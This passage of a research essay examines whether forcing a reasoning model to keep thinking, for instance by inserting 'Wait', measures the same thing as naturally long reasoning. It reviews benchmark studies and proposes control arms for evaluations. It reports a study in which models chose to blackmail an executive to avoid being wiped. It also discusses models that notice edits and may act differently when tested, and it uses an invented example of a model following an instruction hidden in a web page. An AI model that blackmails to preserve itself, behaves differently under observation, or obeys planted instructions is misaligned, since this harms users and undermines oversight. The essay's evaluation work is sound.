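Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 95 of 100 samples, and forcing lowers this to 80. If forcing only makes the model's responses more random, the 15 additional failures would come from that randomness rather than from an argument for complying in its reasoning. Refusal would still be the model's usual response, and forcing should also increase refusals of harmless requests that the model normally accepts.

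If the inserted word hints at an error, the result depends on which word is used. "Wait" suggests that the decision just before it was a mistake, whether that decision was to refuse or to comply. A different string might produce a different refusal rate with the same amount of thinking, so the 80% would partly measure how the model responds to doubt.

The stop explanation is the most worrying for this kind of experiment. When a request is obviously harmful, a model may settle on its response quickly and be nearly certain to stop. Forcing would then take the model furthest from its training on the requests where its natural behavior is most consistent. The forced traces might include failures that would almost never occur without forcing, and could miss failures that develop when the model reasons at length without being forced.

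## Natural and imposed length compared in the same studies

To find out whether forcing creates failures of its own, researchers need to compare forced traces with naturally long ones. Several studies have come close to this by lengthening a model's reasoning from outside in one experiment and sorting its untouched traces by length in another. The results often disagree, sometimes even on the direction of the effect. Much of the disagreement arises because the model produces a natural length along with the answer, rather than having the length assigned to it.

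### Why natural length is an outcome

Imposed length is like the dose in a drug trial. Researchers assign it, so patients on a high dose should start out no sicker than the rest. Natural length is more like the length of a hospital stay. Patients who stay longer are more likely to die, mainly because sicker patients stay longer.

Long traces can be less accurate than short ones because they come from harder questions. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right in about 500 tokens each, and 40% of hard questions right in about 5,000. Across all the traces, accuracy falls from 95% to 40% as length grows, even if reasoning longer made no answer worse. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found this pattern on GPQA, where models did worse on the questions that made them reason longer. Models from different companies also tended to write long traces on the same questions,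 so something about the question must affect the length.

However, trace length only roughly tracks difficulty as people judge it. Human difficulty labels for the GPQA questions hardly predicted trace length, and average lengths were similar across the three hardest categories. *Performative Thinking?*, a study that trained models from scratch to examine the link between trace length and problem complexity, calls that link brittle.

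Differences in question difficulty can also make a test look better at judging responses than it is. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) scored each of 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 responses by how often R1's other attempts at the same problem were right. This score uses nothing from the response itself, yet it ranked a right response above a wrong one 87% of the time. Bulut also rebuilt a published test that seemed to predict success from a model's internal activations after only four tokens. The test ranked right responses above wrong ones 85% of the time across problems, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, among responses to the same problem.

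Researchers can control for question difficulty when comparing lengths by sampling several responses to each question and ranking them from shortest to longest. Each rank then contains one response to every question. But the responses still differ in their reasoning, and a mistake in that reasoning can cause both a long response and a wrong answer.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that on every question, 60% of a model's samples take a direct route and reach the right answer in 500 tokens, while the other 40% take a wrong turn and reach a wrong answer in 2,000. With five samples per question, the shortest is right unless all five are wrong, so it is right 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵). The longest is right only if all five are right, which happens 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Accuracy is 91 points lower for the longest samples than for the shortest, even though adding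 tokens to a trace never makes its answer worse in this example.

Wrong responses can also be shorter than right ones. Bulut examined 256 responses per problem from the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation and found two problems where the right responses were four to six times as long as the wrong ones. On those problems, the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

### Forcing and selection in s1

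Muennighoff and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment with s1-32B on AIME 2024. They summarized each method by a scaling slope. If f(a) is the accuracy of a run that used a thinking tokens on average, the slope is the average, over all pairs of runs with b > a, of

(f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a)

With budget forcing, accuracy was higher when the model used more tokens (a slope of +15). On the same 30 problems, accuracy was lower at higher token counts (a slope of −35) when each problem was resampled until the trace fit under a length limit.

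The signs of these slopes are more informative than their sizes, because the paper gives no units and the average puts heavy weight on pairs of runs with similar token counts. For example, one extra correct answer between runs 200 tokens apart adds more to the average than ten extra correct answers between runs 5,000 tokens apart.

Muennighoff and colleagues think short traces tend to be on the right track from the start, and they illustrate this with a geometry problem about segments of length one that slide along two axes. In the correct trace, which took 3,981 tokens, the model worked out the star-shaped curve that all the segments touch and read the answer off it. In the wrong trace, which took 5,923 tokens, it treated this curve as a circle, which led to an equation with no valid solution. The model detected a problem, tried other approaches, returned to the circle and finally picked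 a point that doesn't satisfy its own equation. The mistake came well before the end, and the model spent much of the remaining trace trying to recover from it.

The short trace was also rare. The earlier version of the model that produced both examples needed 199 tries on average to stay under 4,000 tokens, but only one to stay under 8,000. A tight limit therefore selects unusually smooth solutions, especially on problems that normally take much longer.

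"From the start" may be too strong, however. When Bulut compared responses to the same problem, the rebuilt test couldn't separate correct responses from incorrect ones at any of ten points between the 4th and the 512th token. A version trained specifically for such comparisons did only slightly better than chance. Bulut used different problems and a smaller model, but the results suggest that whether a response will be correct is often decided after the opening, or in a way that such a test can't detect.

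The +15 slope doesn't isolate the effect of forced continuation either, because the budget-forcing curve includes truncation. Only its three rightmost points come from blocking the end-of-thinking token (two, four and six times). The lower points come from cutting the model off, so much of the upward slope reflects how badly the model does when interrupted. At a 3,500-token limit, budget forcing cuts traces off unfinished, whereas the selection experiment keeps only traces that finished within the limit. Budget forcing also used greedy decoding, while selection sampled at a temperature of 1.

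The same paper also shows that the sign of the slope can depend on whether a token limit actually restricts length. When Muennighoff and colleagues only stated the limit in the prompt, the slope was −24. The model couldn't count its tokens reliably and stayed within the limit in just two of five runs, so its length still depended largely on the problem and the path its reasoning took. When software also enforced the limit, the slope was +13. In a separate test, the model averaged 8,033 tokens when the prompt asked for short thinking and 6,109 when the prompt didn't mention length.

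### Instructed budgets and ranked samples

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, testing nine reasoning models: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o-series, Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Inverse scaling here means that results get worse as reasoning gets longer.

In the controlled design, the system prompt gave the model a thinking budget of up to 16,384 tokens, added a phrase such as "think harder" and told it to use every token. The o-series had no such budget, so the study used the API's low, medium and high effort levels instead. The study did not block the end-of-thinking token, so each model could still stop on its own. Requested budgets had only a modest effect on actual reasoning length.

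They then grouped the responses by requested budget and plotted each group's average accuracy against its average length. This is sound because if a model gets confused, rambles and answers wrongly, the response stays in its assigned group, just as a good drug trial compares patients by prescribed dose. Confusion in individual runs therefore can't by itself create a slope in the plot.

In their natural design, Gema and colleagues used a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking and didn't mention a budget. They sampled five responses per question, ranked them by length and plotted the accuracy of each rank.

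The experiments used four main tasks. In Misleading Math, the model has to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant statements full of numbers. The answer is always 2. Misleading Python uses code snippets to distract the model instead. In the grades task, the model predicts a student's grade from hours of study, sleep and other habits. The zebra puzzles are logic grids in which the model uses many clues to determine who sits where.

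The table shows how many of the nine models got clearly worse or clearly better as reasoning grew longer, by the paper's classification. Results for the rest were flat or noisy.

| Task | Instructed budgets | Samples ranked by length |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Math | 3 worse, 3 better | 7 worse, 0 better |
| Misleading Python | 3 worse, 3 better | 2 worse, 0 better |
| Grades, no examples in the prompt | 4 worse, 1 better | 2 worse, 0 better |
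| Zebra puzzles | 0 worse, 4 better | 9 worse, 0 better |

Of the 36 combinations of model and task, 11 improved with a larger instructed budget and none improved with natural length. Part of this gap arises because the controlled design includes runs with thinking turned off, while even the shortest sample in the natural-length ranking contains some thinking. On Misleading Math, for example, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved when they went from no thinking to a little, then leveled off. Their improvement therefore shows that some thinking is better than none, but it is weak evidence about the effect of going from 2,000 tokens to 8,000.

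The ranking itself probably explains much of the rest. The most dramatic result came from DeepSeek R1, whose accuracy on Misleading Math with five distractors fell from 70% among the shortest samples to 30% among the longest. Instructed budgets produced no such fall. If length alone lowered accuracy, longer instructed traces should also have been less accurate, at least where the lengths overlapped. More likely, R1 sometimes just counted the items and sometimes tried to use the numbers in the distractors, which took longer and usually failed.

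For Claude Opus 4, by contrast, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both designs, which is much better evidence that extra thinking did harm. In one example, the prompt said that the model had a board game and a video game, and that there was a 13% probability that they were imported. Without thinking, the model answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it arrived at 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages and finally answered 26. Its reason was that 13 times 2 is an even number below a limit given in the prompt.

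Telling a model to use every token could suggest that a question is harder than it looks, much as "Wait" suggests an error. Gema and colleagues checked this with a third prompt that stated a budget but told the model it didn't have to use all of it. The Claude models still got worse on Misleading Math, but Opus 4's decline on Misleading Python became smaller. The wording seems to account for some of the harm but not most of it.

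On the grades task, imposed length looked worse than natural length. Four models got worse with larger instructed budgets, but only two did worse on longer samples when the researchers ranked samples by length. Opus 4 got worse because, as its budget grew, it relied less on study hours, the best predictor of real grades (correlation 0.73), and more on sleep and stress. For one student with a true grade of 7.3, it predicted 7.2 without thinking, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. A few solved examples in the prompt removed this effect for nearly all the models.

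The reversal may occur because a model can make a bad prediction without a long trace. Errors in a puzzle lengthen the reasoning by causing contradictions and backtracking, but a model that gives too much weight to sleep meets no contradiction and has no reason to backtrack. Natural variation in length would then reveal little, and the effect would appear only when experimenters impose a larger change.

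### Self-doubt in the longest puzzle traces

The zebra puzzles show the sharpest disagreement. With instructed budgets, four models improved and the others were noisy. Among ranked samples, all nine got worse. (The paper contradicts itself on R1, whose accuracy under instructed budgets the main text describes as falling markedly and the appendix as flat to noisy.)

Gema and colleagues read the shortest and longest natural traces to find out why. The model worked through the clues in order in the shortest traces. In the longest, it tested one hypothesis after another, tried every possible arrangement and second-guessed deductions it had already made. The researchers describe this as excessive self-doubt that distracts the model from solving the puzzle.

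One example is a puzzle about eight people in a row that asks for the position of the Tennessee Titans supporter. The clues require a squash player, someone who likes fishing and the Titans supporter to be next to each other in that order. In a trace of 6,205 tokens, the model correctly put them in positions 6, 7 and 8. In a trace of 21,774 tokens, it considered the same arrangement but rejected it in its final answer because the person in position 6 likes dancing and the person in position 7 plays tennis. Those facts don't conflict with the clues, because dancing and fishing are hobbies, squash and tennis are sports, and one person can have both a hobby and a sport. The model answered position 5 instead.

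The same confusion occurred in the shorter trace. The model tried other positions and failed before it found that the dancer in position 6 still had no sport assigned, and then it solved the puzzle. Gema and colleagues estimate that a direct solution of a grid this size takes about 6,400 tokens, so the short trace was close to the minimum despite the failed attempts. The long trace is long largely because the model didn't resolve the confusion.

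Gema and colleagues suggest that a stated budget may make models more careful to avoid aimless exploration, which would explain why the decline is weaker in the controlled design. That may be true, but ranking samples by their natural length would produce a stronger decline even if budgets had no such effect, because it places the samples that went wrong among the longest.

Natural and forced traces look most alike when the model doubts itself. But in the long puzzle trace, the model doubted itself because it believed it had found contradictions, whereas a forced "Wait" can be inserted without any such reason.

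### Accuracy can hold while answers become less consistent

Hägele and colleagues compared natural and imposed length on a different measure, the consistency of a model's errors. They divide the expected error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average when researchers sample it repeatedly. Error-incoherence is the share of all error that comes from variance, with both sums taken over the questions:

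error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

Error-incoherence is 0 when a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 when all its errors are inconsistent. For example, suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gets the same six right every time and the other four wrong every time. The second gets each of the ten right in 60% of samples. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but if error is measured by squared distance, the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second 0.6.

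On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues drew 30 samples per question and split them at that question's median length, so both halves covered the same questions. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, but accuracy was about the same. Splitting coding runs by the number of actions the model took gave a similar result.

Larger reasoning budgets in the models' APIs raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence (made errors more consistent) for every model tested except Claude Sonnet 4. Naturally long reasoning, by contrast, went with much less consistent errors.

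The two halves may differ in more than length. The 30 samples came from prompts with ten different sets of worked examples, so the longer half may contain more responses to certain prompts. Each half also had only about 15 samples, while the estimates needed about 30 to stabilize. But the small sample size affects both halves equally, and the same pattern appeared in several models.

On GPQA, a naturally long trace was about as likely to be right as a short one, so we can't conclude from the puzzle results that accuracy generally falls as traces get longer. Whether it does depends on the task, particularly on whether wrong turns take extra tokens to explore.

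Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how the API budgets work. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct errors. To look for signs of this, they counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's traces relative to their length. This frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, errors were less consistent when "Wait" was more frequent. Frequent "Wait"s are therefore not a reliable sign that a model is correcting its errors successfully.

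On this measure, forced continuation may be more like natural length than like a larger budget, because repeatedly inserting "Wait" made answers more varied in Ghosal and colleagues' tests. But those tests measured only how answers varied after one fixed trace, while error-incoherence depends on variation between whole traces. Hägele and colleagues also caution that artificially inserted "Wait"s may not reflect natural overthinking.

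### Continuing a trace or starting again

A long trace can do better than a short one simply because the model had room to finish. It can also do better because the text already in the trace is useful. Bulut separates these with a restart control. The experiment cuts a model's own trace after t tokens, lets the model continue for another B = 1,024 reasoning tokens and records how often it solves the problem. It then gives the model the same total number of tokens for a fresh attempt:

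advantage(t) = solve rate when continuing from t − solve rate of fresh attempts with t + B tokens

For a trace cut at 3,072 tokens, the fresh attempts get 4,096.

Bulut tested two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 math problems by cutting reasoning traces at different points and having the model continue for up to 1,024 tokens. In some traces, the solve rate jumped once the cut passed a certain point. The jump marked the point where the rest of the solution began to fit in 1,024 tokens, rather than a breakthrough in the reasoning. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens in an early set of problems, Ministral solved the same problems from only the first 16 tokens of the trace.

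Only one of the 178 combinations counted as a real breakthrough. To qualify, continuing had to succeed at least 75% of the time and beat a matched fresh start by at least 50 percentage points, on a problem that fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens didn't solve reliably.

The existing text still helped. Bulut examined 13 of Ministral's traces where continuing worked well only from the last cut. In the nine cases with an exactly matched budget, continuing beat starting again every time, with a median advantage of 31 points. This comparison favors continuing, because Bulut chose these traces for their high success rate when continued. Fresh attempts with 8,192 tokens reached a 75% success rate in 11 of the 13 cases, so the earlier text mostly let the model reach the same success with fewer tokens.

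*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gains from giving a model part of a reasoning trace came mainly from the trace's relevant content, not from a longer context or a generic reasoning style.

These findings are consistent with Min-Seek and Delethink, which helped models by deleting old reasoning. Bulut cut traces at preset points, often while the model was still working toward an answer and earlier steps were likely to be useful. Repeated forcing, by contrast, fills the context with different versions of a finished answer, so a forced trace can contain less useful text than a natural one of the same length.

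In Bulut's fresh attempts, the effect of a higher token limit also differed greatly between two small models, Ministral and Gemma. On problems that weren't solved almost immediately, Ministral solved 0% with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, while Gemma stayed between 10% and 12%.

### How far the results apply to forced continuation

These comparisons show that a trend across natural lengths doesn't predict the effect of imposing a length. The two had opposite signs in s1 and on the zebra puzzles. On the grades task, imposed length did more harm than natural length, so natural traces don't give a reliable worst case either. The most trustworthy findings appear in both designs, such as the Claude models becoming more distracted on Misleading Math as their reasoning got longer.

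Few of these experiments tested forced continuation. Gema and colleagues used instructions and effort levels, including in their questions about shutdown, and Hägele and colleagues used API budgets. Bulut let models continue from their own text but did not insert "Wait" or override attempts to stop. On the s1 curve, only the three rightmost points come from runs that blocked the model from stopping. *When More Thinking Hurts* compared forced and natural traces directly, but in only one model.

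An instructed budget also takes effect earlier than forcing. Because the budget is in the prompt, it can shape the model's reasoning from the first token, and the model still determines where to stop. Forcing starts only after the model has finished. A model could therefore perform well with a large instructed budget but badly when forced, or the other way round.

The methods also produce reasoning of different lengths. When Gema and colleagues gave three models instructed budgets on GSM8K and similar arithmetic tests, the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens and their accuracy barely changed. Ghosal and colleagues' heaviest forcing on GSM8K reached about 16,000 tokens and did clear harm. On questions that a model normally answers in a few hundred tokens, researchers may find no naturally long traces to compare with the forced ones.

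## What must hold for a forced trace to replace a natural one

An evaluator who worries about long reasoning may want to know how a model behaves when it happens to think for a long time, or how its behavior would change if it thought longer than it does. These questions need different experiments, and forced continuation can help answer only the second.

### Two questions about long reasoning

Let A be 1 if a trace shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and let L be the length of the trace. The first question asks for

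P(A = 1 | L ≥ ℓ)

which is the share of traces of at least ℓ tokens that show the behavior. Answering it takes no intervention, only enough samples to find the long traces and count. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled problems until a trace fit a length limit, they described the result in these terms, as the distribution of responses given their length. That distribution includes whatever tends to accompany length, such as confusing prompts and wrong turns. For some purposes it should. A company that wants to know how often its model will leak a password during long tasks needs the confusing prompts in the count.

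The second question asks for

P(A = 1 | do(L ≥ ℓ))

where "do", a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the length instead of picking out traces that already have it. A company deciding whether to make its model think longer needs this number.

Forced continuation sets the length, so it could answer the second question. But there are many ways to set a length, and they don't all give the same result. *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026), a study of models for Japanese finance, found that traces ended by force scored several points lower on every task than unforced traces of about the same length. That experiment shortened traces, but the same caution applies to lengthening them. If a behavior becomes more common after "Wait", the evaluator has learned something about "Wait". To claim the same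 for longer natural thinking, the evaluator has to assume four things:

1. The inserted text carries no message about the answer.
2. The edited trace resembles one the model could have written.
3. The added text does the same kind of work as natural reasoning.
4. The result does not depend on which tasks the software pushes past their stop.

### Is the inserted text neutral?

Muennighoff and colleagues appended "Wait" to the trace "to encourage the model to reflect on its current generation", so the word was not meant to be neutral. Their scores with "Wait" differed from their scores when they prevented the model from stopping but inserted no text.

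Appending "Wait" can also reduce the accuracy of models that have nothing to fix. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examines a 9-billion-parameter model whose training repeated the same solutions many times. To test whether that model was merely stopping too soon, the study appended "Wait" to any response that ended before 1,024 tokens or lacked a final answer in the required box. The same rule lowered the accuracy of undamaged models by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and in one case by 9.3. The study attributes the drop to the word itself, though the extra text that followed may account for some of it.

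A "wait" inserted where a model was about to stop can convey more information than one the model writes itself, because the model expects it less. A defender of forcing can reply that reasoning models write "wait" so often that one more hardly matters. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that at 492 places where a model had written the word, the model had given it an average probability of 0.88, so the word added very little information. But this sample contains only places where the model did write "wait", taken from the responses that used it most, and not blocked stops, where the model was about to do something else.

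A better reply is that the evaluator can change the wording and see whether the result changes. *Entertain, then Cancel* did this for early stopping. When the software cut off Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,024 tokens with a phrase about the user's limited time, the model was 21.8 points less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" than it was without thinking. With only the closing tag, the drop was 24.4 points, so the remark about time made little difference. The same may not hold for "Wait" and a refusal, but the test is just as easy to run.

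### Could the model have written the trace itself?

Suppose a model gives the end-of-thinking token a probability of 0.90, "Wait" 0.06 and all other tokens together 0.04. If the software blocks the end-of-thinking token and samples again, the probability of "Wait" rises to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. The possible continuations and their probabilities are then the same as if the model had happened not to stop there. Suppression without a string therefore fully satisfies the premise for a single blocked stop.

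Inserting "Wait" comes close to producing a natural trace, because a model continues from an inserted word just as it would if it had generated the word itself, provided the software inserts the same tokens the model would use, including any line break before the word. The model could therefore have produced a trace with one insertion on its own, though often only rarely. On its own, a model usually continues where the end-of-thinking token has a low probability, whereas forcing mostly makes it continue where that probability is high.

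Sampling settings can widen the gap. Many experiments use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their probabilities reach a threshold such as 0.95. If the end-of-thinking token alone has a probability of 0.97, the model will always stop there under those settings, so ordinary use could not produce any forced continuation from that point.

The words a model chooses also depend on its internal state just before it writes them. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found a small set of internal features that raise or lower the probability of "wait" in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. Many of these features also affect the kind of reasoning that follows, such as restarting, recalling a fact, expressing uncertainty or double-checking. A forced "Wait" may come when none of these features are active.

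### Inserted and resampled sentences

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this premise. It compares sentences inserted into a model's reasoning with sentences the model itself had produced at the same point. In the main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that it will be wiped at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The study used 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and ran similar tests on a whistleblowing scenario.

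They edited these traces by inserting sentences that might deter the model, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or called for a pause ("Wait, let me think about this more carefully"). They wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from other models or from the same model's reasoning in a different sample. For comparison, they cut the trace at the chosen point, let the model write many possible next sentences, and kept those with the intended meaning.

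*Thought Branches* counts only these resampled sentences as on-policy. Even a sentence from the same model is off-policy if it comes from a different context.

The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. In the blackmail scenario, models ignored 24.5% to 27.6% of the off-policy sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. The rates of immediate changes of plan were more similar, at 62.0% to 64.7% for off-policy sentences and 67.4% for resampled ones. Many off-policy sentences thus diverted the model briefly without changing its final action.

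A model gives the same probabilities for the same text, whoever wrote it, so the resampled sentences must have worked better because of their wording or how well they fit the context. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds to the plan just before it, while "But I'm not sure", taken from another model, could go almost anywhere. The experiment therefore partly compares specific objections with generic ones. "Wait" is about as generic as possible, so forcing it could lead researchers to underestimate how much a model's behavior would change if it developed its own doubt.

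Choosing an insertion to which the model assigns a high probability may not be enough. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent construct sentences using token probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. A high probability for "Wait" at the blocked stop is therefore some evidence that the forced trace can replace a natural one, but it isn't conclusive.

On math problems, by contrast, models ignored only 9.2% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3% of the resampled ones, although the resampled sentences had a slightly larger average effect (3.84 against 3.49 on a five-point scale). Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in math depends less on context than a change of strategy does. If so, the math benchmarks on which researchers developed forced continuation are unusually favorable to inserted text, and success on them is weak evidence that forcing will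 work for decisions such as refusals.

The experiment is a limited guide to forcing. All the blackmail traces came from cases where the model had chosen blackmail, so the inserted sentences had far more room to lower the rate than to raise it. The insertions also came in the middle of the reasoning, and none of them overrode an attempt by the model to stop.

In the same work, the model wrote "Wait" on its own 30% less often when a multiple-choice question came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The hint made the model less inclined to backtrack, and software that inserts "Wait" on a schedule would override that tendency.

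### Do models notice edits to their reasoning?

A model that recognizes inserted text might conclude that it is being tested and change its behavior. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) looked for such recognition in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using harmless either-or questions such as tea or coffee. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted reasoning toward the other option, cut it off mid-sentence and let the model continue. Afterward they asked the model whether someone else had written any of the earlier text.

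Claude Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on this question, which is the average of its success rates on edited and untouched text. It never flagged untouched text, so it must have flagged about 35% of the edited traces (2 × 67.6 − 100). With the most explicit prompting, it flagged 95% of them.

Whether a model recognized an inserted passage often didn't match whether it followed it. Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position in 48.6% of cases, and in about half of those it didn't identify the text as foreign. Rewriting the passage in another model's style made Claude models more likely to recognize it but hardly affected whether they went along with it. That depended on whether the passage contradicted the model's usual preference. An evaluator who checks only whether the model noticed an edit will therefore miss many cases in which the edit changed its behavior.

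These figures may not apply to Claude's hidden reasoning. The interface didn't allow edits to that reasoning, so the inserted passage went into a visible thinking block in the reply, which the model may treat differently.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited the reasoning of four large open models. When warned that their reasoning might have been altered, the models detected the edits only modestly better than chance. Without the warning, they did no better than chance. Most failed to notice reliably even when the second half of their reasoning was missing, except on competition math, where accuracy tended to be higher. The models were no better at detecting edits to their own traces than to other models' traces, which suggests they were spotting oddities in the text rather than recognizing their own style.

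The models found conspicuous additions more easily. When Napa and colleagues told them that someone had added an irrelevant step, the models picked out the right step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one benchmark. They located a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time. Napa and colleagues also cite informal 2025 experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, in which models rarely flagged edits but did so more often when the edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

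All of these edits were larger than a single "Wait". One extra use of a common word should be very hard to spot, but ten uses, each after a finished answer, might be easier to notice. An evaluator could ask models about their traces after one, four and ten insertions and include untouched traces as a control. The control is essential because *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether they detected something. The opposite error also occurs, as in the tests by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding runs.

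### Does the added text do the same work?

A naturally long trace is often long because the model hasn't found an answer yet, whereas a forced trace is long because the model had an answer and couldn't stop. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that forcing models that already check their work encourages them to second-guess themselves and search for alternatives instead of progressing from a stable point. In the Japanese finance study, which fixed traces at set lengths, models sometimes wrote a line such as "So the final answer is D" and tried to end the trace without deeper reasoning. Such tokens lengthen the trace but may otherwise have little in common with the search for a solution.

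Natural traces also contain a lot of text after an answer, as Kang and colleagues found in math. Forced text might reasonably stand in for this final checking, but it is a poor substitute for the search that precedes the answer. When a model refuses a request within a few sentences, there may be no such search to imitate.

Matching the number of tokens doesn't solve this problem. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) tried different length limits on finished traces from two years of AIME. A limit of 12,000 words improved results in both years, but much tighter limits quickly became destructive, so some long traces were useful and others weren't. The study concludes that the two can't be told apart by length alone. A comparison between forced and natural traces should therefore also record what each passage does, such as considering something new, checking an earlier step or repeating it.

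### Which tasks does the software force?

A minimum-length rule extends only traces that would otherwise end below the minimum, so it measures the effect of more thinking on the tasks that normally get the least. The share of forced traces can also differ between models. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, the rule forced 74% of one model's responses after one kind of further training and 91% after another. In the second case, the forced responses had a median length of 6,688 tokens, and almost half of them hit the token limit.

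Comparisons between models can mislead when a rule forces a different share of each model's traces. Suppose forcing makes a behavior 10 percentage points more common in forced traces. If the rule forces 30% of one model's traces and 90% of another's, the overall rates rise by 3 and 9 points. The second model looks three times as sensitive to long thinking, although forcing has the same effect on both.

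Using the same number of insertions for every task removes this distortion, but not the one that arises because some tasks react much more strongly than others. When Zhou and colleagues let models continue from correct answers, most of the losses came from a few problems. An average over all tasks can therefore be a bad estimate for the tasks on which the model naturally thinks for a long time. The evaluator can report results for each prompt and make the main comparison on prompts that sometimes produce long traces without forcing, since other prompts provide no natural long trace to check the forced result against.

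### Control arms

Each premise has a matching check, which an evaluator can run as a separate arm of the experiment.

| Arm | What the software does | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression without a string | Blocks the stop and samples another token | The effect of continuing, without an added word |
| Neutral string | Inserts a word such as "Next" at the blocked stop | The meaning of "Wait", as opposed to any insertion |
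| Same word elsewhere | Inserts "Wait" in the middle of the reasoning | Whether the word matters more at the stop |
| Shared prefix | Samples many unforced continuations from just before the stop | Forced against voluntary continuation of the same text |
| Matched natural traces | Samples the same prompts until some traces reach the forced length | Forced against naturally long thinking |

In the suppression arm, the model may write "Wait" on its own as soon as the software blocks the stop. The evaluator should count how often this happens, because if it happens most of the time, the arm hardly differs from inserting the word. The probabilities of "Wait" and of the end-of-thinking token at every blocked stop are worth recording for the same reason. In the earlier illustration, "Wait" had a probability of 0.06 before the block and 0.6 after it, and the second number is more relevant.

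The neutral string should have about as many tokens as the word it replaces, and the traces that follow should be equally long. *ROM* (2026) provides useful controls for a method that cuts reasoning short when a detector flags overthinking, then adds a cue for the final answer. One control keeps the whole trace and adds only the cue, which had a small effect. Others cut traces by the same average proportion regardless of content. If the method keeps 70% of the tokens, one control cuts every trace at 70% of its length and another cuts each at a random point between 40% and 100%. For forcing, an evaluator could extend the neutral-string traces until they are as long as the "Wait" traces.

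The experiment needs a separate arm that varies where "Wait" appears, because *Oops, Wait* found that the word plays a different role once the model has settled on an answer. If "Wait" changes a refusal only when it comes right after the decision, the likely cause is doubt about that decision. If it has the same effect anywhere in the trace, overriding the model's attempt to stop matters less.

Sampling from a shared prefix gives the cleanest comparison. All the samples have the same prompt and the same reasoning up to the stop, so only the random draw determines whether the model stops or continues, and comparing the two groups works like a small randomized trial. The method needs many samples when the model is very likely to stop. At a stopping probability of 0.9, 1,000 samples yield about 100 continuations, and at 0.99 only about 10. The evaluator should include all the continuations,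 since keeping only the long ones would bring back selection by length.

Before natural traces are matched with forced ones, those that hit the token limit should be filtered out and analyzed separately. When Zhou and colleagues sorted unforced traces by length, accuracy fell by about 9 points for every additional 512 tokens in both of their main models. Among traces that the model had ended itself, the drop was only 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger, so much of the apparent decline came from traces that had hit the limit.

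### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator measures how often a model follows an instruction hidden in a web page, with 400 traces in each arm. All the numbers here are invented.

| Arm | Traces showing the behavior |
|---|---|
| Natural traces | 12% |
| Suppression alone | 15% |
| Forced continuation with "Wait" | 24% |
| Naturally long traces on the same prompts | 14% |

Without the middle and bottom rows, the evaluator would probably report that longer thinking doubles the rate, from 12% to 24%. But suppression alone raises the rate by only 3 points, to 15%. The other 9 points, three quarters of the rise, appear only when the software inserts "Wait".

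The word "Wait" accounts for those 9 points only if the traces in both forced arms are about equally long. If "Wait" also led to twice as much text, length could explain part of the difference. Inserting a neutral string such as "Next" would show whether the meaning of the word matters. If "Next" gave 15%, the doubt implied by "Wait" would be the likely cause, but if it gave 24%, any insertion at that point would have the same effect.

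The evaluator's first question is how often this model follows the hidden instruction when it happens to think for a long time about these prompts. In the naturally long traces, it does so 14% of the time. The "Wait" arm overstates that rate by 10 points, and suppression alone overstates it by 1 point. Of the two, only suppression looks like a fair substitute for natural length here.

With 400 independent traces per arm, the 9-point difference has a standard error of 2.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 3-point effect of suppression has a standard error of 2.4 points and could easily be noise. The match between 15% and 14% is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +6 points. If the percentages stayed the same, the evaluator would need roughly 2,400 traces per arm to show that the two rates are within 3 points of each other.

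Even then, suppression and naturally long reasoning could make the model follow the hidden instruction at similar average rates but on different prompts. The evaluator would have to compare the results prompt by prompt to find out whether both methods reveal the same vulnerabilities.

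## Alignment-relevant behavior measured under imposed length

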